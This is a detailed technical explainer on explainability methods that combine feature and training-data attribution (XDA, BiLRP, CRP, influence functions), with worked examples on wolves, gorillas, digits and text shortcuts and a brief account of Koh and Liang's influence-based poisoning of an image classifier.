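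SemanticLens chooses images by activation, so it can mislabel a neuron like channel 350, whose strongest activations don't reflect how the network uses it. Its labels also depend on what the second model can recognise.

Dreyer and colleagues used the method to examine how a ResNet-50 network recognises oxen. Some of the relevant neurons matched expected features such as curved horns, but others matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person", because these often appear in the dataset's photographs of oxen. The researchers then generated pictures with these features but no ox, and measured how well the network's logit for "ox" separated them from real photographs of oxen, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The separation was above 0.98 when each picture had only one of the features. It fell to 0.91 when each had all three, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions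 for more than half of those pictures. Each feature alone was therefore a weak shortcut, even though its neurons had been relevant. The researchers also examined 26 ImageNet classes and found relevant neurons for background or misleading features in every one.

SemanticLens includes a measure of whether a neuron encodes several concepts. It divides the embeddings of the neuron's images into two groups, adds up each group, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. A high value means that the second model embeds the two groups differently. The groups may still share a feature that the first network uses, such as the coarse texture of artichokes and alligator skin, so a high value doesn't prove that the neuron has two functions.

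The ox example may contain such a neuron. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in layer 3 as encoding long-furred animals on green grass, but elsewhere they trace the "Indian person" concept to a neuron with the same number in the same layer. Either the neuron responds to both concepts or one of the numbers is wrong. If it responds to both, its relevance for "ox" could come from a legitimate feature, a shortcut or a mixture of the two.

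Dreyer and colleagues also suggest that retrieving the images that most strongly activate a neuron can identify the training data responsible for a misleading concept. These images are worth checking for palm trees or watermarks, but strong activation doesn't show that the network learned the concept from them. Showing that would require tracing the concept itself back to the training data, for example by estimating how the neuron would change if certain images were removed.

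## Heat maps on the test image and the training image together

A DualDA score shows how much a training photograph counted for or against a prediction, but not why. XDA, the second half of DualXDA, traces the score back to the pixels of both images. With the wolf picture, one can use it to check whether the foxes counted against "wolf" because of their muzzles, their colour or the field behind them.

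### From one score to two maps

The DualDA score of training example $x_i$ for class $c$ is a coefficient times a dot product, so it is a sum with one term for each embedding entry $m$:

$$r_m = \lambda_{ic}\, f_m(x_i)\, f_m(x)$$

A term is large if the entry is strongly active in both images. XDA uses these terms as the starting relevance for two LRP passes:

1. Run both images through the feature extractor and store their activations.
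2. Compute $r_m$ for every embedding entry.
3. Starting from these values, run LRP down to the pixels of the test image, using the test image's activations.
4. Starting from the same values, run LRP down to the pixels of the training image, using the training image's activations.

In the BiLRP example, the embedding was (ears, ears plus grass), or (2, 3) for the test picture and (1, 4) for the training picture. If the training picture has a coefficient of 0.5, its DualDA score is 7, and the starting relevances are 1 and 6.

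In the test picture, all of the first entry's relevance goes to the ears. The ears also supplied two thirds of the second entry, so they receive 4 of its 6, and the grass receives 2. In the training picture, the ears supplied only a quarter of the second entry:

| | Ears | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test map | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Training map | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

The test map shows which parts of the test image account for this one training example's score, and the training map shows the same for the training image. The values in each map add up to the DualDA score, apart from what biases and the epsilon rule absorb. The maps don't show which part of one image goes with which part of the other, which requires BiLRP's scores for pairs of parts.

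With a coefficient of −0.5, every number in the table would change its sign. In a network like VGG-16, whose embedding comes after a ReLU, the starting relevances of a proponent are never negative and those of an opponent are never positive. But a proponent's map can still contain blue (negative) areas. Suppose the ears raise an embedding entry by 3 and the snout lowers it by 1, giving it a value of 2. If the entry starts with a relevance of 2, the ears receive 3 and the snout receives −1. A blue snout in a proponent's test map therefore means the snout made the test image less similar to that training image.

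### Why the test maps add up to the ordinary heat map

If one adds up the starting relevances of all the training examples for a single embedding entry, the result is

$$\sum_i \lambda_{ic}\, f_m(x_i)\, f_m(x) = w_{cm}\, f_m(x)$$

because the weight vector $w_c$ of DualDA's support vector machine (SVM) is the weighted sum of the training embeddings. The right-hand side is that entry's term in the logit, which is where ordinary LRP would start. In the layers below, each neuron passes on fixed fractions of its relevance, and for the test image these fractions are the same in every pass. It therefore makes no difference whether one adds up the relevances before the backward pass or adds up the finished maps after it.

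The training maps have no such sum, since each belongs to a different photograph.

The test maps add up exactly to the heat map of the SVM's logit if one treats the last layer the same way in both. They match the network's own heat map only as well as the SVM matches the network's last layer. Yolcu and colleagues compared the two last layers using the cosine similarity of their weights and of their logits, and the agreement of their predictions. Overall they found a close match, with most values highest at $C = 0.001$. They tested a small digit classifier, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, but the wolf maps come from a VGG-16. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so the summed maps could have the right pattern but the wrong magnitude.

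The match is easy to check for a particular picture with two LRP passes. One starts from the SVM's weights and gives the sum of all the test maps, and the other starts from the network's own weights and gives the ordinary map. If the two look different, XDA is splitting up a heat map that isn't the network's.

Each training image adds a pair of maps, so ten training images produce 20 maps. A person can look at only a few pairs, and the method therefore works best when a few training examples account for most of the logit.

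### The wolf's snout

Yolcu and colleagues used XDA to find out why the snout counted against "wolf" in the ordinary heat map. They split the map among the strongest proponents (all wolves) and the strongest opponents (all foxes).

The ears and fur of the test wolf had positive relevance for every proponent described, but the snout's relevance varied. In the two strongest proponents, the wolf's snout was hidden or hard to see, and the snout in the test image had negative or barely positive relevance. The next two proponents showed the eyes and snout clearly. For these, the test wolf's face had high positive relevance, and the training maps were also strongest at the eyes and snout.

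For the foxes, the negative relevance in the test picture fell mostly on the eyes and snout, and the training maps marked the foxes' eyes and noses. So the maps point to the foxes' faces rather than their colour or the field behind them.

The ordinary map combines these effects into one number for each pixel. If two training wolves contribute 3 and 2 to the snout's relevance, and two training foxes contribute −4 each, the ordinary map shows −3. Yolcu and colleagues conclude that the network uses the snout to match the test picture with some of the training wolves, but associates this kind of face more strongly with foxes. Someone who saw only the total might conclude instead that the network hadn't learned that wolves have snouts.

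The maps fit this explanation well, but they cover only the top few training images, whereas the ordinary map is a sum over all the support vectors. Another class of animal with a similar face could also contribute to the snout's negative total through many small scores. Adding up the snout's relevance separately for all the wolves and all the foxes would show whether the foxes account for that total. Retraining the network without the foxes that have prominent muzzles, then checking whether the snout still counts against "wolf", would be a more direct test.

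The maps are less informative about the background. Yolcu and colleagues describe the individual maps in terms of the animals and do not say how much the grass and leaves around the top wolves contributed to their scores.

### A dalmatian in a photograph labelled "collie"

The strongest opponent of another AwA2 prediction, "dalmatian", was a training photograph labelled "collie" that showed a collie and a dalmatian side by side. Because of its label, the photograph could only count against "dalmatian", the correct answer, and it does so more strongly the more its dalmatian resembles the one in the test picture.

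The training map separated the two dogs. The dalmatian was blue, so it was the part that counted against the prediction, while the collie was red. Yolcu and colleagues say the collie is red because it looks different from the test picture and is therefore not evidence against "dalmatian". This seems incomplete, since a region that had nothing in common with the test picture would have a relevance near zero. To be red in an opponent's map, the collie must have lowered some of the activations that the two images share. Without the collie, the photograph would probably have been an even stronger opponent.

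The problem is that the dataset gives each photograph only one label. Cropping the photograph or changing its label might fix this, but removing collies in general would not. A person could have guessed this by looking at the photograph. The maps are more useful when it isn't obvious which part of a photograph matters. For example, the black and white patterns of cows and of a blanket also counted against "dalmatian" for the same test picture, and someone who saw only a list of opponents might not have thought of the blanket.

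The other examples that Yolcu and colleagues present also show the test map changing from one training image to the next:

- In a picture of a rabbit, the fur counted in favour when the training image was a rabbit, but it also counted against "rabbit" because many opponents had fur of a similar colour. Few other animals have such long ears, so the ears were the main evidence in the ordinary heat map.
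- In an ImageNet picture of a bee house, a beekeeper's hat counted in favour only if the training image showed a similar hat. The opponents contained other box-like structures.
- For a handwritten 0, the strongest proponent was a 0 whose loop wasn't closed, and the gap had negative relevance in its training map.

The gap in the 0 is a patch of empty background. The basic LRP rule gives no relevance to a pixel with a value of zero, so it cannot mark a missing stroke on a black background. The flat rule in the first layer does not depend on pixel values, so the map can show absences. However, relevance on an empty patch may just have spread there from a neighbouring stroke.

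### Removing parts of a digit

Yolcu and colleagues took one handwritten 2 and tested whether the maps predict what happens when the test image changes. They used a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Of the five highest-scoring training digits, the top three had an upper arc like the test digit's, and the other two did not. The test maps for the top three gave the arc high positive relevance. The test maps for the other two gave much less relevance to the arc and more to the base.

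If these maps are right, removing the arc from the test digit should hurt the top three more than the other two, and removing the base should do the opposite. The researchers made both changes and recomputed the scores of the same five training digits. The average reductions were approximately as follows:

| Part removed from the test digit | Three training digits with an arc | Two training digits without one |
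|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 70% |
| Arc | 67% | 51% |

Both differences are in the expected direction. Without the base, the order of the five training digits stayed the same. Without the arc, the two digits that lacked an arc moved up from the last two places to second and third, and the five maps became more similar.

However, the differences are fairly small compared with the overall reductions. Every score fell by more than half, whichever part the researchers removed. The two reductions add up to 127% for the top three digits and 121% for the other two. A heat map divides up exactly 100% of a score, so no map could have predicted the size of both reductions. Some embedding entries probably respond to the arc and the base together, so removing either part switches them off. The test therefore supports using the maps to judge which part matters more for which training digit, but not to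 predict how much a score will change.

The experiment also provides no direct evidence about the training maps, because the researchers edited only the test digit. One could test these maps by erasing the arc from a training digit and computing its new similarity score. Retraining the network on the edited digit would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the arc mattered for what the network learned.

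One digit is also very little evidence. The paper's large benchmark evaluates the DualDA scores, not the maps, and the abstract of the published version by Yolcu et al. describes the verification of XDA as qualitative. For one of the benchmark's measures, the researchers added a small box or a frame to some of the training images, so that the network learned to associate it with a class. They then checked whether DualDA ranked the altered images highly. One could also use these images to test the maps against a known answer, by measuring how much of the relevance in the training maps falls on the box.

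### Gorillas and their infants

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) later applied XDA to a larger, more modern network, a vision transformer based on DINOv3 that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. One of DualXDA's developers took part, so the study is not fully independent.

The transformer learned to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same gorilla and has no class scores to explain. The researchers therefore trained linear probes on its hidden activations to predict a gorilla's sex, and used XDA to explain the output of an SVM probe. The SVM is itself the classifier being explained, rather than a surrogate for another one, so its DualDA scores add up to the output that XDA explains.

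The probes worked well on gorillas that neither they nor the fine-tuned transformer had seen in training. At best, they scored a photograph of a female higher than one of a male in 91% of all possible pairs. To test whether the transformer itself uses sex to recognise gorillas, the researchers shifted the activations of a hidden layer along a probe's direction, toward the opposite sex, and found the other gorillas with the most similar embeddings. For 24% of the photographs, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with less than 4% for shifts in random directions. The maps therefore explain a probe for a feature that affects the transformer's output.

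To adapt the backward passes to the transformer, Nolting and colleagues used AttnLRP but held the attention weights constant, as Vasileiou and Eberle had done for BiLRP, because this conserved relevance much better. Their LRP rules gave black pixels no relevance, so a gorilla's dark fur against a bright background would have been almost blank in the heat map. To fix this, they measured each pixel's difference from the average colour of the image instead of from black.

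In most images, the relevance concentrated on the face and on parts of the body that differ between the sexes. But when a female was nursing an infant, the infant often had high relevance too. Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut. An infant at the breast is good evidence that a gorilla is female, but a probe that relies on it could do worse on females without infants or on males with an infant nearby. The researchers examined maps for selected pairs of images and didn't measure how much the infants affected the probe's accuracy. A simple way to measure this would be to cover the infants and recompute the probe's output.

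The training images with the highest scores were often atypical. Blackbacks, maturing males that can be hard to distinguish from adult females, were about four times as common among the support vectors and other top contributors as in the training data. This is to be expected of support vectors, and it means XDA's training maps will often show why a borderline animal influenced the decision, and only rarely which features the network associates with a typical male or female.

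A gorilla's high score also didn't mean that the probe depended on that gorilla's photographs. When Nolting and colleagues removed all the photographs of one gorilla and retrained the probe, the 91% figure changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Removing some of the top contributors even improved the probe.

### When all the test maps look alike

Nolting and colleagues also found that the test maps were often nearly the same for every training image, except that the colours were reversed for the other class. The embeddings all pointed in almost the same direction, so the starting relevances for any two training images were nearly proportional, and LRP turned them into nearly proportional maps.

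Suppose that the test image has the embedding (10, 1). A female training image has the embedding (10, 1) and a coefficient of 1, and a male one has (10, 2) and a coefficient of −1:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female training image | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Male training image | −100 | −2 | −102 |
| Sum | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first entry accounts for about 99% of the relevance in both maps, so the maps look the same apart from their colours. But the first entry's contributions cancel in the sum, so the output of −1 depends entirely on the second entry, which is barely visible in either map.

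Ten similar test maps that all highlight the face may therefore only show what all gorilla photographs have in common, and they are not ten separate pieces of evidence that the face matters. The problem was less severe in the wolf example because the test maps differed clearly between training images. It seems sensible to calculate the cosine similarity of the top training embeddings before interpreting the maps, and to look at the sum of the test maps as well as the individual ones.

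This could also affect language models, which Yolcu and colleagues name as a future application of DualXDA. The gorilla study shows that XDA's backward passes can be run through a transformer, but the SVM would be much harder to fit for a language model because each word or word fragment in the vocabulary would be a class and each position in the training text would be a training example. If the embeddings at these positions also shared a large component, the test maps would highlight much the same words in the prompt for every training passage.

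## How the decompositions fit into one sum

In the gorilla study, most of the relevance in the XDA maps cancelled out when summed over all the training images. An ordinary heat map can also be blank where two training images made large contributions with opposite signs. Both effects follow from the formula for the logit of DualDA's support vector machine (SVM), which is a sum of many small terms. LRP, DualDA, BiLRP, XDA and one form of CRP differ in which of these terms they add together.

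### Deriving the sum

DualDA divides the logit among the training examples, and each score is a dot product with one product for each embedding entry $m$:

$$\text{logit}_c(x) = \sum_i \lambda_{ic} \sum_m f_m(x)\, f_m(x_i)$$

LRP can divide each activation $f_m$ among the features of the input. Let $r_{jm}(x)$ be the relevance that feature $j$ receives when an LRP pass on $x$ starts from entry $m$ alone, with relevance $f_m(x)$. If the pass conserves relevance, these values add up to $f_m(x)$. The same holds for the training example, whose features have the index $j'$. Substituting both sums gives

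$$\text{logit}_c(x) = \sum_i \sum_m \sum_j \sum_{j'} \lambda_{ic}\; r_{jm}(x)\; r_{j'm}(x_i)$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one training example, one embedding entry, one feature of the test input and one feature of the training example. This follows from the methods' definitions rather than from experiments, so it provides no evidence that a given term is meaningful.

There are far too many terms to look at. For a VGG-16 network with images of 224 by 224 pixels and an embedding of 4,096 entries, a single training image has about 10 trillion. Every method therefore adds up most of them:

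| Method | Keeps separate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | Test features | $\sum_m w_{cm}\, r_{jm}(x)$ |
| DualDA | Training examples | $\lambda_{ic}\, f(x_i) \cdot f(x)$ |
| XDA, test map | Training examples, test features | $\lambda_{ic} \sum_m f_m(x_i)\, r_{jm}(x)$ |
| XDA, training map | Training examples, training features | $\lambda_{ic} \sum_m f_m(x)\, r_{j'm}(x_i)$ |
| BiLRP, times the coefficient | Training examples, test features, training features | $\lambda_{ic} \sum_m r_{jm}(x)\, r_{j'm}(x_i)$ |
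| CRP at the embedding, heat map | Embedding entries, test features | $w_{cm}\, r_{jm}(x)$ |
| CRP at the embedding, score | Embedding entries | $w_{cm}\, f_m(x)$ |

In the LRP row, for example, summing over the training features turns $r_{j'm}(x_i)$ back into $f_m(x_i)$. Summing $\lambda_{ic} f_m(x_i)$ over the training examples then gives the weight $w_{cm}$, so the training data no longer appear in the formula. The result equals a normal LRP pass, for the same reason that XDA's test maps add up to the ordinary heat map.

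Achtibat and colleagues describe a heat map as a superposition of many processes inside the model. In this sum, an LRP map adds up contributions from both embedding entries, which CRP can separate, and training examples, which XDA can separate. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of factor. All three get their scores from the same terms here, but only because the last layer is linear and its weights are a sum of training embeddings.

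One can also keep more indices than any of these methods does. In an appendix, Yolcu and colleagues start XDA's backward passes from one embedding entry at a time, which gives a pair of maps for each combination of training example and entry. With thousands of entries, one can only look at the few that contribute most.

CRP at an earlier layer doesn't fit into the sum, because the sum has no index for that layer's neurons. Suppose the test picture's ears have a relevance of 1 for some embedding entry, and 0.7 of this passes through a channel for pointed shapes and 0.3 through a channel for fur. CRP for the first channel would keep 0.7 of the term and discard the rest, so it splits terms instead of adding them up. One could add an index for the layer, but the sum would then have even more terms, and every further layer would need its own index.

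### When the sum is exact

The methods agree exactly only if they use identical LRP rules, and the published experiments used different ones. Eberle and colleagues used the gamma rule for most of VGG-16, while Yolcu and colleagues combined the epsilon, z-plus and flat rules. The totals of a BiLRP table computed with the first settings would not match XDA maps computed with the second, although both would explain the same score.

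The choice of rules affects only the results that keep input features separate. DualDA scores and CRP scores at the embedding don't need a backward pass, so they are the same under any rules.

The derivation also needs relevance to be fully conserved. If biases and the epsilon rule absorb 10% of the relevance of every embedding entry in both images, an XDA map adds up to 90% of the DualDA score, because only one backward pass affects its total. The BiLRP table adds up to 81% of the similarity score, because it multiplies the results of two backward passes.

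If the SVM has a bias, a similar gap arises at the top of the network, because the bias is represented by a 1 in every embedding that does not depend on any pixel. DualDA includes the bias's contribution, which is $\lambda_{ic}$ for each training example, but no heat map can show it. One can list it as a separate feature.

### Cancellation in a small example

Suppose that a picture has three features: ears, snout and grass. The first embedding entry is ears plus snout, and the second is grass. There is one training wolf and one training fox, with coefficients chosen for illustration and not fitted by an SVM:

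| | Ears | Snout | Grass | Embedding | Coefficient for "wolf" | DualDA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | | |
| Training wolf | 1 | 0 | 2 | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Training fox | 0 | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | −0.25 | −1 |

The weight vector for "wolf" is 0.5 · (1, 2) − 0.25 · (2, 0) = (0, 1), so the logit is 1. This is also the sum of the two DualDA scores. The heat maps of the test picture are:

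| | Ears | Snout | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XDA, training wolf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| XDA, training fox | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| LRP | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the LRP map, the animal seems irrelevant and only the grass counts. The XDA maps show that the ears and snout counted for "wolf" because of the training wolf, and equally strongly against it because of the fox. CRP at the embedding doesn't show this either, since it gives the first entry a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. Only separating the contributions by training example shows that the 0 is 1 − 1.

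The LRP map is nevertheless correct about what the classifier does. Erasing the ears from the test picture lowers the wolf's score from 2 to 1.5 and raises the fox's from −1 to −0.5, so the logit is still 1. The LRP map is therefore the right one for predicting how this classifier will react to a changed picture. The XDA maps would be misleading here, as they were for the gorillas.

XDA also gives the reason for the zero, which is useful to someone who can change the training data. If the wolf's coefficient stayed the same, removing the fox would change the weights to (0.5, 1). The logit would rise to 2, and the ears and snout would contribute 0.5 each. Refitting the SVM would probably change the coefficient, so this is only a rough guide.

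Real DualDA scores can also largely cancel. Yolcu and colleagues summed the positive and negative scores separately for AwA2 and found that the two totals became closer in size as they increased the SVM's parameter $C$. If the negative total is 90% of the positive one in size, only a tenth of the positive total is left in the logit. The negative total was 53.7% of the positive one for LiSSA and 98.7% for TRAK, but these methods' scores don't add up to the logit, so their ratios don't measure cancellation in it. The totals also don't show whether the cancellation happens at the snout or in the background.

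Finding that out for the whole training set takes two LRP passes rather than a map for every support vector. One can sum $\lambda_{ic} f(x_i)$ over the proponents and run an LRP pass from the resulting weights, then do the same for the opponents. The two maps add up to the ordinary map of the SVM's logit, so if a region is strong in both maps but weak in their sum, the proponents and opponents cancelled there.

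The same method works for any group of training examples, so a single pass for all the foxes would show how much of the negative relevance on the AwA2 wolf's snout came from them.

Contributions can still cancel after the training examples are separated, because XDA and BiLRP sum over the embedding entries. Suppose the test picture's snout raises one entry by 1 and lowers another by 1, while the training picture's ears contribute 2 to each. BiLRP's score for this pair of features is then 2 − 2 = 0. Relevance can also cancel between hidden neurons in lower layers, and CRP can reveal this.

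### What XDA loses compared with BiLRP

For a given training example, XDA's two maps are the row and column totals of BiLRP's table, multiplied by the coefficient. For the training wolf in the example, the table is:

| | Training ears | Training snout | Training grass | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ears | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test snout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test grass | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Column total | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

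Multiplying the totals by 0.5 gives a test map of (0.5, 0.5, 1) and a training map of (1, 0, 1). According to the table, the two pictures match in a sensible way, animal with animal and grass with grass. But the following table has the same totals:

| | Training ears | Training snout | Training grass | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ears | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test snout | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
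| Column total | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A network with this table would confuse animals with grass, but its XDA maps would be exactly the same. No linear extractor could produce this table from these two pictures, but a deep network could, because a feature's effect on an embedding entry can differ between pictures.

The loss is much greater for real images. With the 8 by 8 squares that Eberle and colleagues used, BiLRP's table has 65,536 entries, while the two XDA maps together have 512. Multiplying the maps doesn't recover the table. In the example, it would spread each row's total over the columns in proportion to the column totals, so the test ears and the training grass would get a score of 0.5 instead of 0.

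*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a similar relationship for pairs of features within one input. It scores pairs by applying a feature attribution method twice, and a feature's pair scores add up to its ordinary score. Within one input, "ears with grass" and "grass with ears" always have the same score, but with two inputs they can differ, since the ears may be in the test picture and the grass in the training picture, or the other way round.

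According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, scores for single features are not enough to explain a similarity model, because such a model multiplies the embeddings of its two inputs. XDA partly avoids this problem by holding one image's embedding fixed while it explains the other. For a fixed training image, the DualDA score depends only on the test image, so it can be divided among the parts of the test image. Finding which parts of the two images matched still requires scores for pairs of parts.

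Readers of XDA maps can easily overlook this limit. In the original DualView paper, Yolcu and colleagues examined a slanted handwritten 9 that the network mistook for a 3. They concluded from the maps that the network was matching three horizontal strokes in the training 3s to parts of the 9. This is plausible, but the maps only support the claim that these strokes and these parts of the 9 were relevant. The maps could look the same if the network had matched the top stroke of a 3 to the bottom of the 9.

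### Which method suits which question

An LRP map is the natural choice for showing which parts of a test picture the classifier relies on. It takes one backward pass, and it can start from the network's own logit, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate. Separate maps for the proponents and opponents would show whether a pale region is unimportant or the result of cancellation.

DualDA's ranked list may be enough to answer questions about the training set. In one MNIST example, Yolcu and colleagues found that the strongest opponent of a handwritten 3 was another 3 mislabelled "5", an error that is visible without a heat map. XDA is useful when an influential photograph contains several things that could explain its score. It needs only one pass on each of the two images, so running it for the top ten or twenty training examples is practical.

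BiLRP takes a pass on each image for every embedding entry, so it is better suited to a few pairs that have already been chosen. It is necessary when the question is about the match itself. With the astronomical tables, marking the digits in both tables wouldn't have shown whether a model matched equal numbers or simply any digits. BiLRP also works on embeddings that have no classifier, where DualDA and XDA have no logit to divide. When Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find shared logos and printed annotations, they explained the embeddings themselves and not a classifier's output.

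These methods can separate two patterns that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and the shape of a bird's eye, only if different neurons represent the patterns and those neurons are kept separate, as they are in CRP. Applying CRP to a hidden layer usually separates such patterns better than applying it to the embedding, although the results then no longer fit into the common sum.

The sum also can't show what the network would have learned from a different photograph, such as one with the fox's muzzle hidden, because every term is computed with the trained extractor and the coefficients fixed. Finding that out requires retraining the network on the edited photograph or using gradients to estimate how the edit would have changed training.

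## Finding the influential part of a training example with gradients

A training photograph's score depends on its pixels, so we can use gradients to calculate how changing the pixels would change the score. This is a simple form of training feature attribution, which scores the parts of a training example by how much they contribute to its influence on a test prediction. XDA also does training feature attribution, but it first replaces the network's last layer with a surrogate, a support vector machine. Using gradients doesn't require a surrogate and works with almost any score.

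### Differentiating the score

The general recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a training data attribution method and a training example $x_i$.
2. Hold the test input $x$ and the trained parameters fixed, so that the score depends only on $x_i$.
3. Differentiate the score with respect to each feature of $x_i$.

For influence functions, which multiply two loss gradients and the inverse Hessian, the third step gives

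$$\nabla_{x_i}\,\text{score}_{\text{IF}}(x, x_i) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_{x_i}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i)$$

The last factor is a matrix that describes how each pixel affects the training example's gradient for each parameter. For a ResNet-50 network and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has nearly 4 trillion entries, but it doesn't have to be computed in full. The first two factors form a single vector that doesn't depend on the training image. The dot product of this vector with the training gradient is one number, and standard software can differentiate it with respect to the pixels.

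Koh and Liang derived this formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* by asking what would happen if someone replaced a training example with an edited version and retrained the model. This amounts to removing the original and adding the edited version, so the estimated effect is the difference between their two influence scores. If the edit $\delta$ is small, the test loss changes by approximately

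$$-\frac{1}{n}\; \delta \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\,\text{score}_{\text{IF}}(x, x_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. For text, one can't change a word by a tiny amount, but one can swap the word and compare the two scores directly.

### Altered photographs and missing children

Koh and Liang mainly used the derivative to attack a classifier. They trained only the last layer of an Inception v3 network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For each test image, they slightly adjusted the pixel values of a training photograph in the direction that raised the estimated test loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the changes so small that rounding to ordinary 8-bit pixel values would have erased them.

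Altering one training photograph reversed the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images that the network originally classified correctly (57%). Altering two reversed 77% of the predictions, and altering ten reversed all but one. The researchers retrained the last layer each time, so these results are good evidence that the derivative predicts real effects of training, at least when the feature extractor is fixed.

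However, the attack also suggests that these effects may be hard to see in a heat map. It moved the photographs by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but moved their embeddings by about as much as the corresponding average distance in embedding space. A pixel can therefore have a large derivative even if a person would see nothing of interest there.

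Koh and Liang also noted that the derivative can be used to identify which features of a training example are most responsible for a prediction, and they tried this on hospital records. A logistic regression model used 127 features to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 who hadn't, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

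For one of these children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The derivative showed that the feature marking patients as children contributed substantially to their influence. This was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 other features had larger weights.

### Finding artifacts in text

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "training feature attribution". The researchers used "artifacts" to mean shortcuts that arise from how people collected a dataset. A ranked list of training texts is especially hard to interpret when the texts are long, so they also scored the words in each text.

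They fine-tuned BERT on several classification tasks and scored the training texts with RelatIF and with embedding similarity. RelatIF divides an influence score by the size of the parameter change that the training example causes, which prevents examples that affect every prediction from dominating the list. They scored the words with gradients or Integrated Gradients. They also tried a method without gradients, which fits a small classifier to tell the most influential texts from the least influential ones by their words, then lists the words with the largest weights.

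The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews contained a rating such as "8/10", and inverting the rating reversed 34% of the model's predictions. For each of 100 test reviews with a rating, the researchers extracted the top word from each of the most and least influential training reviews and listed the five most frequent words. They then checked whether the list included a number from 1 to 10.

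The second task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. Models often answer "yes" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. In the test pairs, the second sentence contained only words from the first, so a heat map of the test pair couldn't separate shared words from other words. The training pairs did contain other words, so the researchers checked whether the top-scoring word in an influential training pair appeared in both sentences. This would happen 16.7% of the time by chance.

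| Scores for training texts | Scores for words | Rating found (%) | Shared word found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (test review only) | Gradients | 64 | – |
| None (test review only) | Integrated Gradients | 78 | – |
| RelatIF | Gradients | 98 | 37.9 |
| RelatIF | Integrated Gradients | 78 | 39.5 |
| RelatIF | Word classifier | 48 | – |
| Similarity | Gradients | 84 | 71.6 |
| Similarity | Integrated Gradients | 53 | 80.9 |
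| Similarity | Word classifier | 99 | – |

Combining the two kinds of attribution can help, but no combination did best on both tasks, and two combinations found the rating less often than Integrated Gradients applied to the test review alone. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know which combination to choose.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found shortcuts that they believe nobody had reported before. Their method suggested that a model relied on words and punctuation such as "white" and "!" to detect toxic language in tweets. Masking "white" reversed 33.3% of predictions and masking "!" reversed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. A question-answering model seemed to rely on the form "Is X the same as Y?". Changing such questions to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23%.

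The researchers then inserted shortcuts into film reviews and asked nine graduate students, a small sample, to find them. With only a list of influential training reviews, the students identified 3.7% of the shortcuts, and most gave up early. They identified 31.6% with Integrated Gradients on the test review and 47.0%, the best result, with RelatIF and gradients combined. All of these methods need test inputs on which the shortcut affects the prediction, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider finding such inputs the biggest difficulty.

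### Splitting a training passage by position

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scored parts of training passages without differentiating with respect to the input. They studied language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. A language model applies the same weights at every token position, so its gradient for a passage is a sum with one term $g_t$ for each position $t$. Substituting this sum into the influence score gives

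$$\text{score}_{\text{IF}}(x, x_i) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x)^\top H^{-1}\, g_t(x_i)$$

The terms add up to the passage's score, whereas derivatives generally don't. This helps in finding the relevant phrase or sentence in the 512-token passages the researchers used.

The update at each position depends on activations that contain information about earlier tokens and on error signals from later predictions, so a term does not isolate the effect of one word. If the model gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop can get a high score even though deleting it would change little.

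The scores also appear one token too early. When the model completed "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", one influential passage was about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations. In the phrase "President George Washington", the map marked "President", because the model predicts "George" at that token. Grosse and colleagues add that they learned little from whether a token's score was positive or negative.

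They also tried to estimate the effect of erasing a token. For a token that the model predicts, they removed its part of the loss. For a token that the model reads, they set its embedding to zero, but they didn't consider this a satisfying definition of erasure. Most of their maps use the simpler sum.

### Was XDA the first joint method?

Koh and Liang published the basic formula for combining feature attribution with training data attribution in 2017 and used it to explain a prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also combined the two in 2021. Yolcu and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the original DualView paper of 2024 that their XDA explanations were the first to show which features of the test and training inputs were responsible for a training example's impact.

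XDA seems to have been the first to explain a training example's contribution to a prediction on both the test input and the training input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had shown a test question next to an influential training question and highlighted words in both. But their highlights in the test question explained the prediction as a whole, so they would have been the same next to any other training question, whereas XDA's test map changes with the training example. BiLRP had linked features of two inputs in 2020, but to explain their similarity score, not a training example's contribution.

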